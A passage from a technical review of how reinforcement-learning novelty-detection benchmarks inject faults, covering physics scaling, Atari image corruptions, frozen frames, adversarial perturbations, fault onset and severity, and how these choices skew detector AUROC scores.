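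The mismatch between position and velocity also gives detectors a clue that they would not have in the field. A simple check that compares each change in position with the recorded velocity would need no training to catch the scaled increments in flight, but it would miss a real change in payload. Good scores on this injector are therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a heavier craft. Near the ground, scaling can also put the legs below the surface, and the physics engine then pushes them out.

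A second version applies the scaling only on steps where the agent commands the main engine. This resembles an overpowered engine, but it also exaggerates gravity and movement on those steps. The labels still count the many steps with the main engine off as abnormal. If the policy fired the main engine on a quarter of the steps, a detector that caught every altered transition and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of only about 0.63. The best detector in OOD-RL-Bench scored 0.636, so the low score may be due as much to the labels as to the detectors. Scoring the altered steps separately would show how much the labels contribute.

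Mittag and colleagues also have a gradual version of the scaling, which models slow mechanical wear. It has the same physical flaw.

An injector can avoid these problems by directly changing the parameter it is meant to change. For example, Robust Gymnasium's Environment Disruptor sets the damping and friction of a robot's joints to random values within a chosen range, and the simulator then computes the motion. The disruptor makes this change by editing the model file. MuJoCo reads that file only when it loads the model, so a benchmark that introduces the change mid-episode has to change the values in memory instead.

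### Changes that have no effect yet

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, altered a task in which a robot arm picks up a box and carries it to a target. In the normal version, the agent succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. It succeeded in 82 when the box was 20 times as heavy, but in only 14 when the box was twice as large in each dimension.

The box's weight does not affect any reading until the gripper touches it. The labels still mark every step of a heavy-box episode as abnormal, which probably helps explain why all three detectors scored below 0.80 on these episodes. Moving the onset to first contact would make the labels fairer, but experimenters can do this only if they know how the fault affects the agent's readings.

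The success rate was high, but reward alone would understate the harm done by the extra weight. The robot dropped the heavy box from more than 10 centimetres in 30 episodes, but in no episodes of the normal version. Only 18 episodes failed, so at least 12 of the drops happened in episodes that counted as successes.

Haider and colleagues also test the agent with the normal box placed near the edge of the table. They group this test with the changes in weight and shape, but the physics stays the same and only the starting position is unfamiliar. Prashant and colleagues separate the two cases, calling changes to the physics "environment-based" and unfamiliar starting positions "state-based".

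Experimenters can measure how much a physics change affects each step. They take the current state and action, run one step in the normal simulator and one in the altered simulator, and record the difference:

δₜ = f̃(sₜ, aₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here f̃ is the altered simulator. If the environment is random, both runs must use the same random numbers. For CartPole with heavier gravity, δₜ is zero when the pole is upright and grows as the pole leans further. A detector that misses steps where δₜ is large has failed. If δₜ is smaller than a prediction model's usual error, a detector that relies on that model's one-step errors can't be expected to notice the change at that step.

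Wider starting positions would make more of these differences visible. CartPole normally starts each reading within 0.05 of zero, and the Farama Foundation documents an option to widen that range, for example to 0.1. Experimenters would have to use the same range for the nominal data, or detectors would learn to flag the wider starts. The policy will still bring the pole upright quickly, so this helps only when the fault is present early in the episode. For later faults, the injector could briefly shove the cart at intervals in both nominal and perturbed runs, so that the agent regularly has to recover from a lean.

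## Altering what image-based agents see

An agent that plays a video game from its screen receives pixels instead of a few sensor readings. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual format for Atari games. A program converts each colour frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and gives the agent the four latest frames together, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each observation therefore has 28,224 pixel values.

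Such and colleagues also note that changing the rules of an Atari game is hard because it requires assembly programming, while distorting the images is easy. Most image-based tests therefore use observation perturbations. Corruptions, such as noise and blur, degrade the image as a faulty camera would. Distractors change parts of the scene that don't matter for the task, such as the background. Attacks are small changes computed to make a particular policy choose bad actions.

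The four-frame format complicates labelling because a faulty frame stays in the agent's input for four decisions. *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2021) corrupts each frame independently with a fixed probability of up to 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, about 34 per cent of four-frame observations contain at least one faulty frame. Labels based only on the newest frame would mark most of these observations as normal. A benchmark should label the whole observation if the detector receives all four frames.

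### Noise, blur and pixelation in Pong

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro use a public software package to corrupt the images in Pong. In the table, x is a pixel's original value, and w and h are the image's width and height.

| Corruption | What the injector does | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | x̃ = x + ε, with a fresh random ε of standard deviation σ for every pixel | σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
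| Impulse noise | Sets p × w × h random pixels to the lowest or highest possible value | p = 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |
| Motion blur | Smears the image at a random angle of up to 45 degrees either way, using a Gaussian kernel 2ρ + 1 pixels wide with standard deviation σ | (ρ, σ) = (10, 3), (15, 5), (15, 8), (15, 12), (20, 15) |
| Pixelation | Shrinks the image to fw × fh, then enlarges it to w × h | f = 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 |

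They scored two detectors, one using the spread of Q-values from DropConnect and the other using the spread from an ensemble. The main results give the best of five trials. The table below also includes the means, which are at most about 0.02 lower.

| Corruption | DropConnect AUROC, best (mean) | Ensemble AUROC, best (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.18 | 0.699 (0.681) | 0.647 (0.635) |
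| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.26 | 0.749 (0.744) | 0.735 (0.731) |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.38 | 0.828 (0.815) | 0.831 (0.825) |
| Impulse noise, p = 0.09 | 0.712 (0.691) | 0.656 (0.652) |
| Impulse noise, p = 0.17 | 0.775 (0.756) | 0.769 (0.759) |
| Impulse noise, p = 0.27 | 0.822 (0.814) | 0.836 (0.830) |
| Motion blur (15, 8) | 0.707 (0.695) | 0.910 (0.897) |
| Motion blur (15, 12) | 0.682 (0.668) | 0.861 (0.859) |
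| Motion blur (20, 15) | 0.685 (0.665) | 0.841 (0.834) |
| Pixelation, f = 0.4 | 0.606 (0.589) | 0.823 (0.823) |
| Pixelation, f = 0.3 | 0.565 (0.558) | 0.634 (0.634) |

The two mildest levels of each corruption have no scores, and neither does the strongest pixelation, f = 0.25. In Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's figures, the ensemble's real advantage is on blur and pixelation, and DropConnect does better on four of the six noise settings. They write, however, that the ensemble does better on every type of corruption.

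Results differed little between trials, but they probably don't show much about how a newly trained ensemble would perform. The ensemble scored exactly 0.823 in all five trials with f = 0.4. Pixelation involves no randomness, so the trials probably reused the same trained networks.

Stronger noise is easier to detect, but stronger blur and pixelation are harder. This may be because noise adds patterns that were absent from training, while blur and pixelation remove detail. Pong's ball is only a few pixels across. Once it fades into the background, the screen looks much as it does between points, when there is no ball, and the networks may agree again. The agent cannot play without seeing the ball, so the detector is least likely to detect the fault when it does the most harm.

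The noise results are also weak, given how easy the noise is to detect. Pong's background is a flat colour, so a program that measured differences between neighbouring background pixels would catch even the mildest Gaussian noise almost every time. An image benchmark should include a check like this as a baseline.

### Display faults in seven games

In *A Metric Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection in Video Games*, Wilkins, Watkins and Stathis (2020) wanted to find bugs in games automatically. They built the Atari Anomaly Dataset from recordings of trained agents playing Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, with about 200,000 frames per game. After recording, they inserted faults at a rate of 0.01 into roughly half of the trajectories, so the agents never reacted to the faults.

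Their detector, S3N, converts each frame into a code of 64 or 256 numbers. Training on normal play brings the codes of successive frames together and pushes those of other frames apart, by reducing

L = max(0, d(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) − d(xₜ, xᵢ) + 0.2)

where d is the squared distance between two codes and xᵢ is a frame from another moment. The anomaly score is the distance between the codes of two successive frames. As few as 60,000 normal frames were enough for training.

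| Fault | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Visual artefacts | 0.854 (Enduro) | 0.991 (Pong) |
| Flickering | 0.9997 (Beam Rider) | 1.000 (the other six) |
| Screen split horizontally | 0.967 (Pong) | 0.995 (Space Invaders) |
| Screen split vertically | 0.970 (Pong) | 0.995 (Space Invaders) |
| Freeze followed by a skip | 0.938 (Pong) | 0.999 (Enduro) |
| Freeze without a skip | 0.0001 (Enduro) | 0.018 (Space Invaders) |

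For flickering and freezes with a skip, Wilkins and colleagues label a transition as abnormal only if the picture changes, which makes the detector's task easier. The high scores for freezes with a skip therefore show that S3N detects the jump when the picture starts moving again, but not that it detects the freeze itself, which is when an agent would need the warning.

S3N also does not account for actions or the direction of time. The distance from one frame to the next is the same in both directions, so a game running backwards would get the same scores as normal play.

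Later work on game bugs moved to three-dimensional games. In *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games*, Wilkins and Stathis (2022) again use only the rendered screen, with a test platform they built for the purpose. *World of Bugs* (2022), which describes the platform, covers both perceptual bugs, which affect the picture, and logical bugs, such as getting stuck or leaving the map. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026) provides 77,969 video clips, each with up to three of five types of bug. The task is to recognise known types of bug, so a good score would be weak evidence that a method can detect an unfamiliar fault.

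### Frozen frames

A frozen frame is hard to detect because it is a genuine picture of the game. Yang and colleagues define the fault as

x̃ₜ = xₜ₋₁

and if it continues, the screen stays at the last good frame. That frame was normal when it first appeared, and its pixels have not changed since. A detector that examines one frame at a time therefore cannot find the fault. It has to compare the frame with earlier ones or with the agent's actions.

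Suppose the screen freezes at step 100, so that frame 99 repeats. An agent that receives four frames at a time gets the following.

| Step | 99 | 100 | 101 | 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in the observation | 96, 97, 98, 99 | 97, 98, 99, 99 | 98, 99, 99, 99 | 99, 99, 99, 99 |

From step 102, nothing moves in the observation. In Pong this would be strange during a rally, because the ball never stops, but it could be normal between points. The policy's action helps distinguish the two cases. If the policy commands "up" and the paddle doesn't move, either the screen or the control has failed, unless the paddle is already at the top.

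With online injection, a repeated command is another clue, because a deterministic policy that receives the same four frames at every step always gives the same command. In Pong, the real paddle might run to the edge of the screen while the picture shows it in the middle.

S3N fails on plain freezes because two identical frames have a distance of zero, the lowest possible score. It therefore ranks nearly every frozen transition below nearly every normal one, which gives an AUROC close to 0. Reversing the rule, so that a distance of zero raises an alarm, would give an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every game.

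The same figures can be used to estimate how often such a rule would raise a false alarm. A frozen transition cannot score higher than a normal one, but it ties with normal transitions in which the picture does not change. If each tie counts as half, as is usual, the AUROC is half the share of normal transitions with no change. That share would be about 3.6 per cent in Space Invaders, 0.9 per cent in Pong and 0.02 per cent in Enduro, where the road is nearly always moving. Requiring several identical frames in a row would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

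A frozen frame is identical to the true one when nothing in the scene moves, but those steps are still labeled abnormal.

Short freezes can also disappear because agents usually skip frames. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) follow the common practice of choosing an action once every four game frames, which reduces 60 frames per second to 15. If the agent receives only every fourth frame, a freeze that repeats fewer than four game frames never produces two identical frames in a row. A freeze that repeats seven (about 0.12 seconds) or more always does if the rest of the scene was moving. For four to six, the result depends on when the freeze starts. A benchmark should therefore give the length of a freeze in frames that the agent receives.

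### Distances inside the policy network

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) apply Mahalanobis distance to images. Because raw pixels are too numerous, they use the 512 numbers in the policy network's last hidden layer and reduce them to 50. They compute a separate mean μ and covariance matrix Σ for each action c, and score a frame by its distance from the nearest group:

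M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

where f(s) is the list of 50 numbers. If these numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, a threshold of 67.5 should flag at most 5 per cent of normal frames. A robust version computes each mean and covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data, so that extreme frames don't distort them.

The tests cover three games with nearly static backgrounds (Breakout, Asterix and Space Invaders) and three with changing backgrounds (Enduro, Fishing Derby and Tutankham). Zhang and colleagues add random noise, attack the policy, or replace frames with ones from another game. Half of the test frames are altered, so guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The table shows some of the results.

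| Agent's game | Alteration | Accuracy, plain version | Accuracy, robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Breakout | Noise, standard deviation 0.04 | 63.3% | 88.5% |
| Breakout | Frames from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Asterix | Frames from Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| Enduro | Noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 65.9% | 95.9% |
| Enduro | Attack, size 0.01 | 99.4% | 95.9% |
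| Fishing Derby | Frames from Tutankham | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Tutankham | Frames from Enduro | 99.1% | 94.9% |

The robust version looks much better, but part of its advantage may come from a stricter threshold. In Enduro it scored 95.9 per cent in five of six tests, which suggests that it caught every altered frame and lost accuracy only through false alarms. If so, it falsely flagged about 8 per cent of normal frames. The plain version's 99.4 per cent means it flagged at most 1.2 per cent of them. The plain version might have caught many more altered frames at the same false alarm rate, and reporting AUROC would have shown whether it could.

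The robust detector for Asterix flagged *fewer* frames from Space Invaders than from Asterix itself, even though a different game should be the easiest change to detect, since a person would notice it at once. The policy network was trained to extract what matters for choosing an action in Asterix, so it may turn a Space Invaders frame into numbers similar to those it produces for Asterix frames. A detector that relies on the policy network can miss changes that don't affect the network's output.

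### Attacks on the policy

An attacker who knows the policy network can calculate which way to change each pixel. One common method changes every pixel by the same small amount ε:

x̃ₜ = xₜ − ε × sign(∇ₓ J)

In Zhang and colleagues' version, J falls as the policy becomes more likely to choose its worst action. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how J changes with each pixel.

The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. In Breakout, the plain version of the detector was 88.3 per cent accurate on an attack with ε = 0.001, but only 51.6 per cent accurate on random noise with a standard deviation 20 times as large. This makes sense because the attack aims to change the output of the policy network, which is the network the detector measures. Good results on attacks are therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a faulty camera.

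Lin and colleagues use a separate network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. They run the policy on both the predicted and the received frame, and raise an alarm if the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Since the attacker targets the policy, the prediction should stay roughly right even if some earlier frames were also attacked. The agent can then act on the predicted frame until the attack ends.

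They tested this on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man, attacking half of the time steps with ε = 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image. Their detector compared well with three detectors that use only the current frame. They counted an attack as abnormal only if it changed the agent's action, a rule that suits a detector based on action probabilities. They also assumed the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker who did could look for changes that fool both the policy and the frame predictor.

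A benchmark should report results for adversarial attacks separately from those for image corruptions. Attacks have to be recomputed for every policy, so two agents never face quite the same test. Attacks also change the image in the direction that harms the policy most, which real camera faults do not do.

### Moving backgrounds, new colours and shifted cameras

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds distractors to six simulated control tasks without changing the physics. A setting β from 0 to 1 controls how strong each distractor is.

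| Distractor | Largest change at setting β | Setting at which the best agents lose half their score |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Turns by up to 90β degrees; distance from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times normal | 0.2 |
| Colours | Each colour channel moves by up to β | 0.6 |
| Background | Video blended into the background with weight β | Below 0.1 |

These figures are for agents that trained without distractors. At β = 0.2 the camera turns by at most 18 degrees, and at a weight of 0.1 the video is only faintly visible. A change's visual impact on a person is therefore a poor measure of its severity. Experimenters who want comparable levels should match them by lost reward.

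The suite measures how well agents perform, and others use it the same way. *MaDi* (2023), for example, compares the rewards of seven training methods on it. No published study seems to use it to score novelty detectors. Its distractors are present from the first frame and either stay fixed for the whole episode (the static version) or change smoothly (the dynamic version). To test novelty detection, experimenters would have to switch them on partway through, as with the Real-World RL suite.

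They would also have to decide whether an alarm is correct when the agent copes with the change. Agents keep more than half their score under fairly large colour changes, so an alarm there might interrupt a robot that is working well enough. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) suggests a useful comparison, although it tests agents and not detectors. It recolours either the bricks in Breakout or the score display and the wall above the bricks. A detector that responds equally to both changes is measuring how unfamiliar the picture is, regardless of whether the change matters for play.

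### Tests that change the game itself

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, a study that appeared at a conference in 2025, use HackAtari, a library of modified Atari games. Their agent has a world model, a network that learns to predict how the game will continue. The model describes the current image xₜ by a code zₜ and keeps a memory hₜ of earlier steps. The detector raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

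KL[p(zₜ|hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|hₜ)] ≤ KL[p(zₜ|hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|h₀)] − KL[p(zₜ|hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|h₀, xₜ)]

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and h₀ is an empty memory. The left side is the model's surprise, or how much the image changes the model's prediction from memory. The right side is how much the image helps when there is no memory. In normal play, the surprise is small and the image is informative. An unfamiliar image can be more surprising and less informative. The inequality then fails, and checking it requires no tuned threshold.

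| Change | World-model AUROC | World-model delay (steps) | RIQN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: invisible cars | 0.99 or more | 0.01 or less | 0.938 |
| Freeway: recoloured cars | 0.99 or more | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| Freeway: cars stop moving | 0.985 | 0.01 or less | 0.980 |
| Kangaroo: floors swapped | 0.787 | 9.9 | 0.541 |
| Boxing: one arm | 0.708 | 52.6 | 0.505 |

Stopping the cars differs from freezing the frame because the rest of the game continues and the agent can still move. The detection delay starts when the change first becomes observable on the screen, so a detector is not penalised for the time before that.

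The AUROC figures use only the left side of the inequality, while the alarms use both, so the two can disagree. On unaltered Atari games, the world-model detector's false positive rate was at most 1 per cent, compared with 17 to 43 per cent for RIQN. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not say whether these rates are shares of time steps or of episodes.

The world-model detector's advantage does not extend to low noise. In an image-based simulated walking task, it scored 0.573, while RIQN scored 0.883. The result also depends on the type of world model. With a transformer-based model, the AUROC for stopped cars fell from 0.985 to 0.681 and the delay rose to 13.4 steps.

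The extension of OOD-RL-Bench includes one image-based game, MinAtar Breakout. Mittag and colleagues combine four small frames into 1,600 black-or-white pixels and reduce these to 128 numbers with a fixed random projection. Their two-model detector scored 0.909 on this game, against an average of 0.958 across all six environments. Without the actions it scored 0.908, so they hardly helped. PEDM scored 0.805, its lowest score in any of the six environments.

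These scores are weak evidence about camera faults, because the injectors are the same ones used for numerical sensors. If they act on the 128 projected numbers, as the description implies, "dropout" sets some of those numbers to zero. Each number combines pixels from the whole screen, so a dead pixel or blocked lens would not have that effect. Corrupting the frames before the projection would test image faults.

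## Setting onset, drift and severity

Besides choosing a fault, experimenters must decide when it begins, how fast it grows and how large it becomes. These settings can change which detector performs best.

### When the fault begins

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro alter the whole episode. Danesh and Fern start the fault at a random step, as do Nasvytis and colleagues. Mittag and colleagues always start it at step 166 of 500.

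Under each rule, a detector can score well for reasons unrelated to the fault. If the whole episode is altered, its length can reveal the alteration. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro test only altered versions on which the agent fails, and a failing CartPole agent has short episodes. If normal episodes last 500 steps and altered ones last 10, a detector that ignores the data and gives earlier steps higher anomaly scores would have an AUROC of 0.99, because nearly all normal steps come later than the altered ones.

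If the fault begins mid-episode, a detector can score well using only the time step. Every abnormal step in an episode comes after every normal one, so a program that used the step number as its score would have an AUROC of 1. A random onset doesn't prevent this when experimenters compute AUROC separately for each episode, as Danesh and Fern do. If experimenters pool the steps of all episodes and the onset is equally likely at any step, the same program still gets 0.83.

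Some detectors' scores rise or fall over an episode even when there is no fault. Mittag and colleagues scored clean LunarLander episodes as though a fault had begun at step 166, so a detector unaffected by elapsed time should have an AUROC of about 0.5. PEDM and four other detectors had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68, and a detector that measures how fast similar trajectories spread apart reached 0.81. Kernel density estimation had 0.38, which means its scores tend to fall as an episode goes on. Comparing perturbed and clean episodes at the same time steps corrects for these trends.

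A random onset matters more for alarms. If the onset were always step 166, a program that raised its first alarm at that step in every episode would have zero delay and no false alarms. If the onset were equally likely at any of the 500 steps, the same alarm would come too early in two thirds of episodes. The detectors in OOD-RL-Bench are fitted only on normal episodes, so they cannot learn the onset directly. However, researchers who adjust a detector after seeing its results could still tune it to step 166.

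With a fixed onset, the fault also always begins at about the same phase of the flight, so the results are little help in judging how well a detector handles a fault that begins when the lander is already on the pad. But every episode has 334 abnormal steps, which makes delays easier to compare. A benchmark can get most of the advantages of both random and fixed onsets by drawing a list of random onsets once and using it for every fault and detector.

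A random onset also needs to be further from both ends of the episode than the length of the detector's window. DEXTER's window is the last ten readings, but Nasvytis and colleagues leave a margin of only five steps at each end. In a 200-step episode, about 5 per cent of their onsets come so early that DEXTER has no full window of normal readings, or so late that its window never fills with abnormal ones.

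Even a random onset can be predictable. If a fault is equally likely to start at any of 200 steps and has not started by step 190, it must start within the next ten. A constant chance of starting at each step, given that it has not already started, avoids this. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), a study of agents that keep learning while their environment changes, uses such a rule from the NS-Gym software library, with a fixed probability at each step of a small change to the physics, within set bounds. If a benchmark started its fault with a chance of 1 in 250 per step, about 13 per cent of 500-step episodes would contain no fault, and experimenters could use those to measure false alarms.

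### Sensor drift and the prediction horizon

In the sensor drift of Danesh and Fern, the program adds noise to one or more readings, and the noise grows with the time step. They give a size for each environment, from 0.00002 in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D to 0.005 in Acrobot, but no formula. The simplest one that fits their description is

õₜ = oₜ + c × t × εₜ

where c is the listed size and εₜ is a random number with a standard deviation of 1.

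If t counts from the start of the episode, a drift that begins late starts with a sudden jump in error. CartPole's c is 0.0002, so a drift that began at step 400 would start with a typical error of 0.08, which for the pole's angle is more than a third of the failure limit. Counting t from the onset of the drift avoids this jump.

The formula also does not explain the rewards. In Hopper, it would give a typical error of only 0.02 after 1,000 steps. The independent-noise injector uses a standard deviation of 1, which is 50 times as large, yet the agent lost more reward to drift (34 per cent) than to noise (28 per cent). Perhaps the errors accumulate. If each step added an error of c × t in the same direction, the reading would be off by 10 after 1,000 steps. Anyone who rebuilds this injector should check the released code and plot the error over time.

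RIQN's prediction horizon mattered most for drift. With forecasts one step ahead, RIQN had a much lower AUROC on drift than on the other sensor faults. Forecasting 10 or 20 steps ahead raised its AUROC on drift considerably, as expected for a slow fault.

Longer forecast horizons made RIQN worse at detecting a sensor shutdown. Danesh and Fern suggest that longer horizons spread the anomaly score over time. A shutdown is obvious in the first faulty reading, so a longer forecast adds error but little evidence. For changes to the physics, the horizon made little difference, though one-step forecasts did slightly better.

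Averaged over all faults, one-step forecasts beat ten-step forecasts in all seven environments, by 0.009 to 0.059. But drift is only one of the eight fault types, so this average mostly reflects sudden faults. A suite with more gradual faults could favour the longer horizon. Running RIQN at both horizons would be a sensible way to cover both kinds of fault, provided that experimenters count the false alarms from both runs together.

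### A ramp in the physics

Mittag and colleagues have a gradual version of their dynamics scaling, the injector that multiplies every change in the lander's state. The scale k steps after the onset is

scale = 1 + 1.5v × min(k / 200, 1)

where v is the severity. At the probable setting of v = 0.8, it rises from 1.0 to 2.2 over 200 steps and stays there for the remaining 134.

Mittag and colleagues also tested PEDM with the scale held constant at each of five sizes. The ramp passes through all five, so the two tests can be compared. The last two columns come from the constant-scale test.

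| Steps since onset of ramp | Scale | Severity with the same constant scale | PEDM AUROC | Normal steps flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 50 | 1.30 | 0.2 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.4 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 150 | 1.90 | 0.6 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 200 | 2.20 | 0.8 | 0.927 | 17% |

PEDM had the highest AUROC on the ramp, 0.869. It scored 0.927 on the constant scale of 2.2, and the early part of the ramp is enough to explain the difference. If PEDM detected each point of the ramp exactly as well as a constant scale of the same size, and did no better than chance at the very start, its average over the 334 abnormal steps would be about 0.84. Its actual score is slightly higher, perhaps because the lander has already gone off course by the time the scale becomes large.

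Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to benefit from the ramp, but it did not rank first. Its average AUROC over all nine injectors was 0.495, which is no better than guessing. This is weak evidence against adding up scores, because the result depends on the measure being summed. If that measure hardly responds to the fault, summing it won't help, and if it also rises in clean runs, the clean sums grow too. Running CUSUM on PEDM's prediction errors would be a better test.

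PEDM's alarms were far less useful than its ranking of steps by score. Its average delay on the ramp was 326 steps. A missed alarm counts as 334 steps, the maximum, so PEDM must rarely have raised an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in held-out normal data, and few faulty steps exceeded it. The detector based on window statistics had a lower AUROC, 0.799, but an average delay of 81 steps.

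### Where the label should start

The ramp itself causes much of the 81-step delay. The scale reaches 1.6 at step 100, so a detector that needs a scale of 1.6 has a delay of 100 steps. If the ramp took 400 steps, the same detector's delay would double to 200. When the scale changed suddenly to its full value, the detector based on window statistics had an average delay of 27 steps.

The nearly normal steps at the start of the ramp also lower the AUROC. By the same estimate, leaving out the first 100 steps of the ramp would raise PEDM's AUROC from about 0.84 to 0.91 without any change to the detector.

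Experimenters could start the label at several points.

| Start of the label | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| When the injector switches on | Exact, and the same for every detector | Counts changes too small to notice |
| When a reference detector can find a constant change of the same size | Leaves out hopeless steps | Depends on the reference detector |
| When one step in the altered simulator differs from the normal one by more than ordinary prediction error | Measures the change itself | Needs both simulators and a choice of model |
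| When the agent's reward begins to fall | Tied to harm | Too late for early warning |

When a perturbation ramps up gradually, the time it switches on is still the best main label, because any alarm before then is certainly false. A later label would count the earlier steps as normal and penalise the most sensitive detectors. It is better to keep the switch-on label and also report a second AUROC that leaves out the early part of the ramp. An alarm during that early part should count as a correct detection.

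The size of the fault when the alarm is raised is more informative than the delay alone. A scale of 1.6 at the alarm, for example, can be compared across ramps of different speeds, at least if the detector responds quickly once the change is large enough. Experimenters can also compare it with the scale at which the lander starts to crash.

### Borrowing schedules from other suites

The Real-World RL suite, by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, can change the physics on several schedules, including random walks, drifts and cycles. It sets new parameters for each episode and holds them constant until the episode ends, so a detector would have to compare one episode with the next. This suits slow wear on a machine, but it gives no way to measure detection delay within an episode.

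Their cyclic schedule imitates a part that wears out and is then repaired. The parameter rises by a random amount each episode and returns to its lower limit when it reaches the upper one. In the easiest CartPole setting, the pole's length goes from 0.9 to 1.1. Its normal length is 1.0, so the pole is abnormal at the start of the cycle, normal halfway through and abnormal again at the end. *Tracking Drift* (2026), which studies how agents learn under changing conditions, also passes through the normal value when it increases body mass linearly from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal. For novelty detection, a ramp should start at the normal value and move away from it.

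The difficulty levels in the Real-World RL suite also do not transfer to novelty detection, because they describe how wide a range the agent has to learn, not how far the environment is from normal. In the humanoid task, the normal joint damping is 0.1. The easiest level varies it between 0.6 and 0.8, and the hardest between 0.1 and 1.2. A detector fitted on normal data would score every episode at the easiest level as highly abnormal, but some at the hardest level as almost normal.

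Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, have schedules that work within an episode. Their library tests how well agents cope with disturbances, but its schedules would also suit a detection benchmark:

- motor strength at 0.8 times normal for the whole episode;
- motor strength falling steadily from 1.0 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps;
- motor strength cycling between 0.8 and 1.2 every 500 steps;
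- a 60-newton push on the body that lasts 12 steps and recurs every 250 steps.

The constant and falling versions end at the same strength, so comparing them would show how much worse a detector performs when a fault arrives slowly. The push and cycle versions need labels that track when the fault is present. The push acts on only about 5 per cent of steps, and in the cycle, motor strength is within 5 per cent of normal about a sixth of the time. The usual rule would label the steps without a push and the near-normal steps as abnormal. The body may take a while to recover after a push, so experimenters should log the push and the recovery separately.

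### How large the fault should be

Danesh and Fern compared the agent's average reward with and without each fault to check that the faults didn't make it fail too soon. The table gives the share of reward lost to four of the faults.

| Environment | Wrong calibration | Sensor drift | Sensor shutdown | Wind from the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 19% | 26% | 17% | 41% |
| CartPole | 15% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
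| LunarLander | 31% | 39% | 42% | 45% |
| Ant | 34% | 34% | 33% | 39% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 29% | 28% | 29% |
| Hopper | 27% | 34% | 28% | 43% |
| Walker2D | 25% | 24% | 23% | 35% |

Danesh and Fern do not consider these losses catastrophic, but whole-episode rewards understate the damage when the onset is random. In the running tasks, a 34 per cent loss over the whole episode means a loss of about 67 per cent after the fault begins, because on average only half of the episode follows the onset. For Hopper in the wind, the loss after onset is about 85 per cent. Experimenters should compare only the rewards after the onset with those from the same period of a clean run with the same seed.

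Nasvytis and colleagues aim for noise levels that cut the reward by fixed amounts of about 1, 25 and 50 per cent, which makes the levels more comparable between tasks. Their agents trained with the noise, and an agent that had not would probably lose more. The losses also do not measure the harm done at the onset, when only the correlation of the noise changes. The method works only if the fault lowers the reward. When they added noise to Acrobot's state, the reward tended to rise, possibly because random pushes help to swing the arm up.

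Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro keep only the versions on which the agent fails, then report each detector's best results, which come from different versions for different detectors. For CartPole's gravity, they give Monte Carlo dropout's score at 5 times normal, DropConnect's at 8 times and the ensemble's at 10 times. These scores can't show which detector is better, because the severity differs too. They report more than one detector on only one CartPole version, in which the pole is four times its normal length. DropConnect averaged 0.880 over five trials on that version and the ensemble 0.883, which is practically a tie, although they conclude that the ensemble is best for CartPole.

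Designers can also set severity by distance from normal. For gravity and motor strength in Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, Chen and colleagues use changes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent in both directions. This would fill most of the gap between the gravity changes in the two 2021 suites. But equal distances don't necessarily cause equal harm. Chen and colleagues also tested a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. At the largest level of each change, the policy kept 95 per cent of its performance under altered gravity but only 33 per cent under image blur.

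The choice of severity can reverse a ranking. These are the average scores in CartPole on the five action, mass and force faults that Nasvytis and colleagues reran:

| Detector | AUROC, minor faults | AUROC, severe faults |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| DEXTER | 0.75 | 0.62 |

PEDM improves as the faults grow because its prediction errors grow with them. DEXTER gets worse, which Nasvytis and colleagues attribute to its need for a longer stretch of data. Under a severe fault, the pole may fall before DEXTER has received ten abnormal readings. A benchmark with only severe faults would therefore have favoured PEDM over DEXTER, and one with only minor faults would have done the reverse.

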